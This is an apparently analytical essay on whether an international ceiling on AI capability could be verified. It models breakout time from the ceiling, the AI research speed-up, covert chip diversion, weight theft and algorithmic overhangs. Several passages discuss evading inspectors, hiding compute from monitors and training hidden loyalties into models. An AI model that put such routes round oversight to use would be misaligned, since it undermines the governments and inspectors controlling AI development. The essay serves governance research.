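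The supply of AI chips has a narrower chokepoint than the supply of centrifuges ever did. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, but no country has learned to make the best AI chips on its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese breakout in the next few years would therefore depend mostly on chips already in the country or rented abroad.

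Controlling production does not affect the chips that buyers already have, and there are many more of those every year. If capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, about three fifths of the capacity at the end of the year was added during it. Governments would have had to account for 20 million H100-equivalents if they had stopped production at the end of 2025, compared with about 50 million if they stopped it at the end of 2026.

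Hidden AI chips need replacing after several years (how many is disputed), which helps inspectors. Uranium-235, by contrast, has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a cylinder buried at Isfahan will be as useful in 2040 as it is today. If an actor could not get new chips, its secret cluster would shrink over a ten-year ceiling. Whether the cluster would also become less dangerous depends on how fast algorithms improve in the meantime.

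### Weights, algorithms and staff

After the 2015 deal, Iran gave up about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium by shipping it to Russia, but a developer that hands over a copy of its model weights still has the original. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a bar of soap. Inspectors could watch a company erase a copy but could never be sure that it was the last one. The owner may also never notice a theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, whereas stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the accounts.

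A capability ceiling is hard to lower. Negotiators can ask a state to dilute its uranium. If they decide they set an AI ceiling too high, they can order developers to delete the best models, but they can't verify that everyone has complied. They also can't recall openly published weights, although the best of those are some months behind the leading closed models.

Each bomb uses up some of a state's uranium, so a state may have only enough for one. A developer that trains one superhuman system, by contrast, can run as many copies of it as its chips allow.

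Capability can spread without anyone copying weights. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this with American models. Uranium has no counterpart to distillation, because observing another state's enriched uranium does not enrich a state's own.

Weights are nearly impossible to control, but they are useless without chips to run them, and getting from a permitted model to a superhuman one would take even more chips. The number of chips a country has therefore still matters, and one with few would gain less from stealing a ceiling-level model than one with many.

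Bomb designs and algorithms are both information, and governments have had little success in containing either. A better bomb design can save some fissile material, but it does not reduce the work of enriching each kilogram, so a fixed limit on centrifuges remains effective until someone builds better ones. Algorithmic progress, however, weakens a fixed limit on chips even if chips never improve, because it reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability.

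Staff used to be a similar constraint in nuclear weapons and AI development, because specialists take years to train. But an AI developer at the ceiling also has AI systems about as good as its human researchers. It can start another thousand copies in minutes if it has the chips, so the size of its research workforce depends mainly on how many chips it has. A secret project would also need fewer people, leaving fewer who might report it.

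An AI developer at the ceiling has systems that can work on their own successors, which has no parallel in enrichment. A large stock of 60% uranium leaves Iran with less enrichment to do, but each centrifuge still works at the same speed. A better AI leaves less work to do and also speeds up the rest, so breakout time can't be calculated as it was for Iran, by dividing the remaining work by a fixed rate.

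### Can inspectors tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have argued that two features of a technology affect whether governments can control it by treaty. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. Both matter because inspectors checking compliance can also learn secrets. Inspectors must look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. Arms control should therefore work best for technologies whose military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and that are not widely integrated.

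Uranium enrichment meets both conditions fairly well. A gas sample shows whether a plant is enriching uranium to 4% or 60%. Iran's economy hardly depends on its centrifuges, since its one nuclear power station has run on Russian fuel. Iran was therefore able to put most of the centrifuges in storage in 2016 without reducing its electricity supply.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply this theory to AI. They concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian systems are nearly indistinguishable and both will be everywhere. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would be an exception. It would need the largest data centres, full of recognisable AI chips, and would stand out from most civilian work. No economy can depend on superintelligence before it exists. Developers could protect most military secrets by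 keeping the training chips away from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would become harder if developers learned to train across scattered sites or with far less computation.

The argument from size was reasonable in December 2024 but has become much weaker. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 companies were running or building more than 60 very large data centres, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. Most of them have an ordinary commercial purpose. In 2025, OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between research and serving around a billion users. An enormous data centre may now just mean that its owner has many customers, and an operator can reassign chips from customers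 to research without any change visible by satellite. Even from inside, research and serving customers can look alike, because much of modern training consists of a model attempting problems that software then grades.

The claim about integration is true, but it is about the wrong object. No economy runs on nuclear warheads either, yet nuclear inspectors spend most of their time on uranium and plutonium, because once a state has a warhead, it is too late. For AI, the equivalent things to inspect are the chips and the ceiling-level systems, which would be about as integrated as a technology can be. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, they do most of the work in the economy by 2036. Dependence is already growing. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

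So the exception for superintelligence, at least in the form Katzke and Futerman give it, does not hold if AI capability stops at human level. Inspectors would need access to machines that also run banks, hospitals and perhaps military logistics. Enforcement would also be less credible. The scenario's plan to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses is believable in the first years, when they are mostly an investment. Once the economy depends on them, a government that carried out the plan would be shutting down its own economy.

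Katzke and Futerman's fallback argument is that verification can be far from perfect. They give illustrative payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other state is holding back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). A state should therefore hold back whenever p is greater than 1/9, so even poor inspections would be enough with these payoffs.

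The result depends heavily on the winner's payoff of 2, which is so low because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its system, or hand absolute power to a few of its own people. A ceiling exists to give researchers time to reduce the risk of losing control. If they succeed and the winner's payoff rises to 9, each state has to be more than 50% confident in the other. At 10 or above, no level of confidence is enough. Progress on alignment could therefore make the ceiling harder to hold, because it would make breaking out look safer.

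Integration does help inspectors in one way, because a developer that moved half its chips to a secret training run would have to cut off customers, who would notice within hours. This only works if the developer has no large reserve of idle chips, so inspectors would need to measure spare capacity as well as total capacity. Governments could also make training somewhat easier to distinguish from serving users by allowing large training runs only at a short list of sites and building the rest so that their chips can serve users but can't easily train a new model together. Engineers would have to make that separation hold against an owner who wants to undo it and has thousands of expert-level AI systems to help.

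## How to estimate breakout time from an AI ceiling

Analysts can still estimate an AI developer's breakout time by dividing the remaining distance by the developer's speed, as long as they allow for that speed to rise. The numbers are hard to find because AI progress has no unit like the SWU. Analysts also have to decide where the distance starts and ends, and published estimates differ on both.

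### Where the ceiling is

A "human level" ceiling is hard to place because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. By late 2026 they had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, yet in August of that year forecasters thought AI would not replace the programmers at a leading AI company until 2027 or 2028. A treaty that banned any system better than top experts at anything would have outlawed the best models of 2026. If it banned only systems better than top experts at everything, a developer could legally build a model far better than any human at AI research by leaving it bad at something else.

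The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, replaces "human level" with a series of milestones. Four of them matter here:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all AI research, and chooses experiments as well as the top human researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
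| Superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Plan A sets its ceiling at top-expert-dominating AI. But ability at AI research matters more for a breakout than average ability, because an actor would need that research to get from the ceiling to superintelligence. Research ability may also reach the human level before average ability does. The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The tasks had checkable answers, which real research often lacks. Still, inspectors who tested only average ability could overestimate how far such a model was from superintelligence.

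### Where the finish line is

One possible endpoint for measuring breakout time is full automation of AI research, after which progress no longer depends on human staff. This endpoint makes more sense for a ceiling lower than Plan A's, such as one just short of an Automated Coder. Systems at Plan A's ceiling are as good as top experts at virtually everything, so they can already do AI research. An actor at that ceiling only has to assign its permitted systems to forbidden work.

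Superintelligence is the more common choice, and Plan A's two-month estimate uses it. Estimates that start from an earlier milestone are longer. One of the AI Futures Model's authors gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year, and a 60% chance within three years.

Governments may care most about a decisive military advantage, which could come before or after superintelligence. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Ten years at that rate would bring a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040, which would matter because missile submarines deter an attack only while enemies can't find them. Many expert-level systems might be enough to achieve this without breaching the ceiling. But a state that secretly built a superintelligence would still have to manufacture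 sensors, drones or missiles, and other states might notice the factories.

A military advantage also depends on what everyone else has. In the debate over Plan A, a member of the AI Futures Project argued that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world where expert-level AI was legal and widespread. The same project might gain a lot if other countries had dismantled their chip industries. Raising the ceiling therefore lets a cheater reach superintelligence sooner but may delay a decisive advantage.

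### A simple model

Take Plan A's ceiling as the start and superintelligence as the finish line. Let D be the distance between them in years of normal frontier progress, meaning the time leading developers would need at their usual pace without help from AI. Let m be the actor's speed relative to the frontier, given how many chips it has, and let a be the factor by which AI speeds up its research. The breakout time is then

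T = D / (m × a)

An actor with a small share of the chips slows down less than proportionally, because it can drop its least useful experiments first. If k is its share of frontier computing, a reasonable first guess for its relative speed is m = k^0.5, so an actor with a quarter of the chips works at half speed.

Suppose D is 2 years and a is 4. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. A covert project with 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents has k = 0.0025, so m is 0.05. It makes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 years of normal progress each year and needs 10 years to finish. If an actor with half the world's computing breaks out openly, k is 0.5 and m is 0.71. The actor makes 2.83 years of normal progress each year and finishes in about eight and a half months.

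Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Covert breakout | Open breakout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 8.5 months |
| D = 1 | 5 years | 4.2 months |
| D = 4 | 20 years | 17 months |
| a = 2 | 20 years | 17 months |
| a = 10 | 4 years | 3.4 months |
| Twice the chips | 7.1 years | 6 months |
| m = k^0.4 | 5.5 years | 7.9 months |
| m = k^0.7 | 33 years | 9.7 months |

The choice of exponent hardly affects the estimate for an open breakout, but it changes the estimate for a covert one sixfold. Both alternative exponents come from the AI Futures Project. Its modellers estimate that ten times as much computing for experiments raises research effort about 2.5-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.4. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that they also estimate that ten times as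 much computing of all kinds makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which gives 0.7. The second exponent is larger because the extra chips also run more AI researchers.

The worked example is therefore flawed in using the same a for both actors. A covert project has to divide its few chips between running experiments and running AI researchers, so it would probably get a smaller speed-up than an actor with half the world's computing power. With an a of 2, the covert project would need 20 years.

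The formula also treats a as constant, but a would probably rise as the actor built better systems. Suppose a starts at 4 and doubles each time the actor covers another quarter of the distance. The covert project then takes two and a half years over the first quarter, 15 months over the second, seven and a half months over the third and less than four months over the last. The total falls from 10 years to 4.7, and the open breakout falls from eight and a half months to four. Inspectors who found the covert project after it had covered half the distance would have less than a year left.

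A rise that steep is far from certain. Better systems speed up research, but each further improvement takes more work to find. In 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations with one author's settings, research taste improves fast enough that each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

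### How much AI speeds up AI research

Nobody can measure *a* for systems at the ceiling, because they don't exist yet. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about weaker systems and mostly about coding. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* compares several estimates of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, and their average estimate was 4. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, including work other than coding. Kokotajlo's own estimate for coding is 2.

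The survey figure is probably too high, since staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The trend is more informative if they overestimate by about the same amount each time. The average answer rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After correcting for an unusually strong model and giving weight to colleagues' doubts, Kokotajlo estimates that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. On that trend, going from 2 to 20 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

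But faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because engineers still have to wait for experiments. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles research effort. Much of the speed-up at the ceiling would therefore have to come from research taste. The August update includes estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value out of each experiment as a median researcher. If AI chose every experiment as well as a top researcher, this alone could give an a of roughly 4. The gain would be smaller at a company whose best researchers already choose most of the experiments, and larger if AI became better at choosing than any of them.

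The forecasts built on such data are fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for relying on time horizons, which measure the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. One parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, and changing it can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. By August the AI Futures Project agreed that the method had "huge weaknesses" and gave more weight to coding uplift. METR's model has fewer parameters to guess, but it ends at automation and so does not estimate the step from there to superintelligence.

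### Whether chips limit the speed-up

Whether a workforce of AI researchers makes a very large difference depends on how well more or better researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts a shortage of chips among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve itself explosively without more hardware. Researchers have to test new methods by training models, so even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they had no chips to train models on.

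Economists describe this trade-off with a function that combines research computing K and research labour L into total research effort R:

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If K is fixed, adding labour can raise research effort without limit when ρ is above zero, but only up to a limit when ρ is below zero. For example, if K and L both start at 1, so that R is also 1, and only labour grows, R never exceeds 2 with ρ = −1 but can reach almost 16 with ρ = −0.25. The AI Futures Model similarly estimates that more coding labour alone could raise research effort at most 15-fold.

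Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic version of the function, labour can largely replace computing, but in a second version, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it can't. The result therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale, which is roughly what the two sides already disagreed about.

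There are some good arguments for expecting a large speed-up. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, and a more efficient training method reduces the compute needed for every later experiment. The AI Futures Project adds that a developer with vast amounts of labour can move to research that needs fewer chips. Human developers have had little reason to explore such research while chips were easier to add than talented staff. Sceptics reply that ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, and that better reasoning has not so far removed the need to test them. This would be a particular problem for a covert project, which may never have enough chips to run the tests.

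*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to a lack of strong evidence. An AI company could supply some by giving a few research teams a tenth of their usual chips for several months and measuring how much they slow down. This would help estimate the exponent in m = k^0.5, which affects the covert estimate more than anything else in the table. Extrapolating from a tenth of the chips to a four-hundredth would still be risky.

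Data could be another bottleneck, because AI systems learn many jobs from examples, and collecting millions of examples of every job could take years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such limits would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. The limits are probably weaker in a breakout than in the wider economy, because an actor that wants better AI researchers can leave most jobs for later, and AI research produces a lot of data.

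None of this rules out an a of 4. A limit of 16 is well above that, and only a severe bottleneck would keep a below 4. If a could never exceed 2, the covert project in the worked example would need at least 20 years and the open breakout at least 17 months. The dispute matters much more to forecasts in which a reaches 50 or 100 and breakout takes weeks.

### Comparing the published estimates

Published estimates range from less than a day to more than a decade, partly because they measure different things.

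| Estimate | Start | Finish line | Computing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, default path | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence | Normal growth | 2 months |
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Normal growth | 16 months |
| The same, growth stopped in 2029 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | No growth from 2029 | 4 years |
| The same, growth stopped in 2027 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | No growth from 2027 | Well over 5 years |
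| *Introducing Plan A*, covert project | AI of about 2029 | Decisive strategic advantage | Up to 1.5% of existing chips | Over 10 years |
| Forethought, deal fails in 2033 | Brink of an intelligence explosion | End of the explosion | 100 times the 2030 level | 2 weeks |
| Forethought, deal fails in 2040 | Brink of an intelligence explosion | End of the explosion | 10,000 times the 2030 level | Less than a day |

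In the simple model, the two months on Plan A's default path imply a large speed-up. With k = 1 and D = 2 years, a would have to average 12. If a averaged only 4, D would have to be eight months.

In the AI Futures Model, the wait for an Automated Coder also depends heavily on growth in the supply of chips. With normal growth and Kokotajlo's settings, an Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If the computing power available for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, and the wait from the start of 2027 is about four times as long as with normal growth. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, it arrives in March 2031, and the wait from then is less than twice as long as with normal growth.

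The difference arises because developers keep their existing chips when growth halts, and the lack of additional chips slows them only gradually. By the model's estimates, experiment computing normally grows two- to threefold a year, which raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55, while growth in staff adds a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Computing therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and without that growth in computing, algorithmic progress eventually slows to about 30% of the pace it would have had. In 2029 the stock of chips is already so large, and automation so close, that much of the remaining progress happens before the slowdown takes hold.

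A covert project is in this position from the start, because it can't easily get new chips and its old ones wear out. But D counts years of progress at a frontier that keeps adding chips. The simple model therefore makes a long covert breakout look too short, but ignoring the rise in a makes it look too long. Both errors could be large, and there is no good reason to expect them to cancel.

### Plan A's covert project

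*Introducing Plan A* reports that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, then supposes that the other side has hidden the remaining 1.5% for a covert project. The summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives a similar figure, with about 99% of AI computing in large data centres that countries could declare. The untraced share is an upper limit on what a covert project could use, because those chips may be in universities, small companies or warehouses in dozens of countries, and no government could collect them all.

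The estimate of what a government could hide is lower. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's analysis of a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. The analysis estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is roughly 0.5%, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Those two figures are consistent if the world has 300 million H100-equivalents by the time of the deal. The scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and at the recent growth rate the total would pass 300 million around five months later. In the storyline where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the 200 million.

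With the inputs from the worked example, a 1.5% share gives a breakout time of 4 years, 0.5% gives 7, 0.25% gives 10 and 0.1% gives 16. So the simple model doesn't support the claim that even a 1.5% share would take over a decade. This is probably because Plan A's covert project starts further back. It hides its chips around the time of the deal, before anyone has an Automated Coder, and has to reach the human level on its own before going beyond it. If D is 5 years instead of 2, a 1.5% share also takes ten years. The worked example therefore matches Plan A's decade mostly by luck, and a covert project that began with a stolen ceiling-level model could be much faster.

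In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team puts the chance that a covert project reaches top-expert-dominating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. This estimate is for reaching the ceiling, not superintelligence. The team member thinks the deal is about five times as likely to dissolve or seriously weaken by then as a covert project is to succeed. One reason for the low figure is that the project could hardly use the expert-level systems the deal allows for its research, since monitors would see its requests. If it had to rely on its own weaker systems and *a* was only 1.5, the breakout time in the worked example would be 27 years instead of 10.

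In the same comment, the covert project has about a thirtieth of the computing that a leading laboratory had before the deal. The worked example sets k by comparing the project with the whole world's computing, but no single developer uses all of that. If a leading laboratory could keep up the frontier's pace on its own, k would be 1/30 instead of 1/400, and the project's breakout time would fall from 10 years to 2.7. The right value is probably in between. Laboratories duplicate much of each other's work, so the frontier would move almost as fast with fewer of them, but they also learn from each other. An estimate that leaves the comparison unstated could be wrong by a factor of three or four for this reason alone.

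Some critics doubt that any calculation based on present methods can rule out a fast covert breakout. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* notes that, by one estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents can do as many operations per second as several million human brains. If someone found a method as efficient as the brain, a secret project would have far more computing than it needed. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that researchers have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and that such sudden improvements, made with far less computing than frontier projects use, have been rare. This is a good reason to give such a breakthrough a low probability. But analysts should add it as a separate risk, because a breakthrough would shrink D suddenly instead of speeding up steady progress, and the formula can't account for that.

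### An open breakout after years of building chips

The estimate of eight and a half months for an open breakout is based on the world having no more computing power than when the ceiling began. Forethought calculates that under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal nearly halted software progress. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

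The simple model gives somewhat longer times because its square root has a weaker effect. An actor with half the world's chips would have k = 50 after the first hundredfold increase and k = 5,000 after the second, measured against the frontier at the start of the ceiling. Its breakout time would fall to 26 days and then to less than three days. D would probably shrink too, because an actor that broke out could immediately adopt every published algorithm that regulators had judged too dangerous to use.

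A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that progress doesn't depend only on computing, because some steps take a fixed time. If researchers have to wait a week to see whether an attempt has worked, a hundred times as many chips lets them make more attempts but doesn't shorten the wait. The AI Futures Project fixed a related problem in its model in August 2026. The earlier version applied each new algorithm immediately, without allowing time to train a new AI system with it. Correcting this made very fast progress less likely in the model.

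These delays belong in the formula as a separate term, S, for the time that neither chips nor AI researchers can remove:

T = D / (m × a) + S

If S is three months, the open breakout takes almost a year when the ceiling begins. After a hundredfold increase in computing it takes about four months, and after a second hundredfold increase it takes just over three. More chips then make almost no difference. But an actor in a hurry could shorten S by training for less time and skipping tests, especially if it feared that others were about to bomb its data centres. Late in a ceiling's life, how long governments have to respond, whether months or only days, therefore depends mainly on how long the last training runs take and how many checks the actor will skip.

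## Whether a ceiling brings more actors within reach of breakout

A breakout time describes one actor, but the risk to everyone else also depends on how many actors have a short one. A ceiling would probably raise that number. Followers catch up with a leader that has stopped, better chips and algorithms make the remaining step cheaper each year, and computing capacity that nobody may use for stronger models builds up as an overhang. How much of this the ceiling causes depends on what it is compared with, since some of these effects would occur without a ceiling or under a lower one. Limits on chips would weaken most of them.

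### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

The best evidence on how quickly followers catch up comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score and uses it to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. In an earlier version of this comparison, the open-weight models trailed by an average of three months. For early 2026, Epoch AI put the average at four months. On its score, that gap is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

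The lag is somewhat longer in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

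Even the shortest of these lags exceeds the two months between top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence on Plan A's default path. If nobody stops, a leader four months ahead reaches superintelligence before its follower reaches the expert level. A race therefore has very few developers within reach of the line, and one of them almost certainly crosses it soon. If the leader stops at the expert level, that follower catches up four months later if it keeps its pace, and one ten months behind does so within a year. The number of developers at the ceiling then keeps growing, and any of them might cross the line.

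Followers could slow down once the leader stops, because they get some of their progress from distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of the leader's models. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. They could still copy the leader's existing abilities for as long as it sells access, and Plan A requires that the public keep direct access to the best permitted systems. Distillation would therefore keep helping followers until they reach the ceiling. Beyond it, they would have no better model to copy and would need new training on problems with checkable answers, which takes a lot of chips.

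A lower ceiling would be easier to reach, so more developers would get there, and sooner. But each of them would be further from superintelligence, perhaps by more than a year if the ceiling were at an Automated Coder.

### One laboratory or dozens

A reader raised this problem in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. The reader had first asked why a covert project would need more than ten years for a step that takes a leading developer one year, and whether the pause would use up America's whole lead. One of the authors replied that the covert project would be slow because it would have few chips. The author also said the lead would not be gone, because by 2040 lie detectors and better verification would make everyone very confident that no covert project existed.

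The reader then supposed that governments had paused AI at the level of Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models. China would presumably build its own equivalent, and nobody could get ahead again because all research would be public. The reader asked whether, if the deal then collapsed, there wouldn't be dozens of laboratories that might build superintelligence instead of one company. Nobody had answered by mid-October 2026.

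The author's reply about covert projects doesn't settle this, because nobody has to hide a project in a collapse. Publishing the research also makes the problem the reader raised worse, since every follower would have the leader's algorithms as well as its own ceiling-level model. The reader would be right unless both sides destroyed their new data centres, which is Plan A's only real answer to the problem. Dozens of laboratories would then know roughly how to build a superintelligence, but few could do it quickly.

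Another comment in the same thread makes a related objection about monitoring. It argues that governments can easily watch two leading laboratories, but would find it harder to watch a dozen on three continents and impossible to watch thousands of companies with large data centres. The longer a pause lasts, the closer the world gets to having thousands of such companies.

Negotiators probably could not keep laggards from catching up, even if they wanted to. China would be unlikely to sign a deal that kept its models a year behind America's, so an agreement would have to allow parity. Plan A also favors the spread of AI because it fears what a monopoly would do with the technology, and it accepts more actors at the ceiling in order to avoid one.

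### How much leaks to a covert project

Plan A estimates how much of the permitted progress a covert project could use under different levels of openness. Total research transparency makes nearly all code and algorithms public. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a secure site, and only redacted reports come out. Algorithmic security keeps those people inside for long periods and lets out almost nothing, perhaps an occasional yes-or-no answer.

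| Estimate | Total research transparency | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | 67% | 47% | 14% |
| Model weights that leak | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| All progress that covert projects could use | 38% | 24% | 7% |
| Safety-relevant information that reaches the outside world | 90% | 40% | 0% |

The overall figures assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data. The other half comes from training computation, which benefits a covert project only if it steals the weights. For total transparency, this gives 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. These are rough guesses, and the team admits that it has no security experts. But the pattern makes sense, because filtering still leaks a lot when researchers go home knowing the ideas, and total transparency doesn't leak everything when some datasets stay closed.

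The plan would also keep model weights closed, and would cap all data leaving a research site at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief would need about twelve days to steal a one-terabyte model, even using the whole channel, and the public could inspect the channel's traffic.

The team recommends total transparency anyway, because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. The United States and China would have to agree on which algorithms to allow and when a stronger system is safe enough to build. If the research is secret, the experts best able to advise the two governments work for the companies being regulated. Publication would let academics and rival companies check the safety claims, and would bring many more people into alignment research. A company or government would also find it hard to train a hidden loyalty into its models if outsiders could follow every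 step. Anyone who cheated would have to fool everyone who read the logs, instead of a small team of overworked auditors.

A less convincing argument for openness is that it should weaken the race, since a company gains little from a better algorithm that its competitors can copy at once. Companies would still gain from publishing better algorithms, because researchers like to publish and companies that let them do so attract good staff, as DeepMind and OpenAI did in their early years. According to a comment in the AI Futures Project's thread, Romeo Dean, one of the plan's co-authors, found this objection compelling when an interviewer raised it, and conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation. A different commenter worries that someone could use newly published methods to make existing open-weight models much more dangerous, and nobody could recall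 either the methods or the models.

The simple breakout model gives some idea of how much the leaks matter. Suppose a covert project starts five years of normal progress short of superintelligence, and the legal developers cover the first three of those years on their way to the ceiling. If 38% of that progress leaks, the project has 3.9 years of progress left to make by itself, compared with 4.8 if 7% leaks. Openness shortens its breakout by about a fifth, whereas four times as many hidden chips would halve it. This supports the team's choice, at least for a project that is short of chips. The leaks would matter much more in a collapse, when developers with plenty of chips could use everything that had been published.

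### The same step for less computing

Algorithms improve with or without a ceiling. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, an online research summary, reports that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At a halving time of eight months, the requirement falls almost threefold a year.

Suppose that training a superintelligence takes a million H100-equivalents when the ceiling begins. A cluster of 10,000 could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre, and it would be enough once the requirement had fallen a hundredfold. That would take about four and a half years at the central rate, less than three at the fastest and nearly eight at the slowest. A commenter on Plan A who also counted cheaper chips estimated that five years of progress could cut the cost of training a given system from a billion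 dollars to between one million and ten million.

Both calculations assume that past rates continue, but a ceiling would probably slow them. Much of the past improvement came from companies racing at the frontier, while Plan A would restrict research on algorithms and get most of its permitted progress from additional chips. Small actors would also miss some of the savings. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)* reports that when researchers test past innovations one by one in small models, the gains add up to less than tenfold, because a large part of algorithmic progress only helps in very large training runs. An actor with 10,000 chips may therefore be unable to benefit from a published method that works on a million chips.

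Without a ceiling, the cost of building a superintelligence would fall even faster, because steadily improving AI systems would be doing the research. But somebody would have built one long before a small cluster could, so the small cluster would matter much less. A ceiling slows the fall in cost, but it also delays superintelligence long enough for small clusters to become a danger. A lower ceiling would slow the fall more, since weaker AI systems contribute less to research on chips and algorithms.

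Limits on chips would help by keeping computing expensive and leaving researchers less of it for experiments. They would have to cover chip design as well as production. One commenter on Plan A thinks a ban on research into more efficient chips might be the most important part of any long pause, because several more decades of improvement would make any AI development after the pause far faster.

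### Evidence on overhangs

If overhangs are common, the history of technology should contain cases where progress stopped for some outside reason while its inputs kept improving, then jumped back towards its old trend once the obstacle was gone. In 2023 a researcher went through several hundred graphs of other technologies and found only one rough match, the land speed record. Drivers hardly improved on the 1939 record until 1963. The war stopped them at first, but it also led engineers to develop the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. From 1963, jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to its old trend.

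Optical cables and particle accelerators also improved rapidly after pauses, but those pauses came from technical problems that engineers eventually solved. When the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, manufacturers could apply thirteen years of advances in industrial methods to alcohol. Yet Americans drank less than they had before the ban, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

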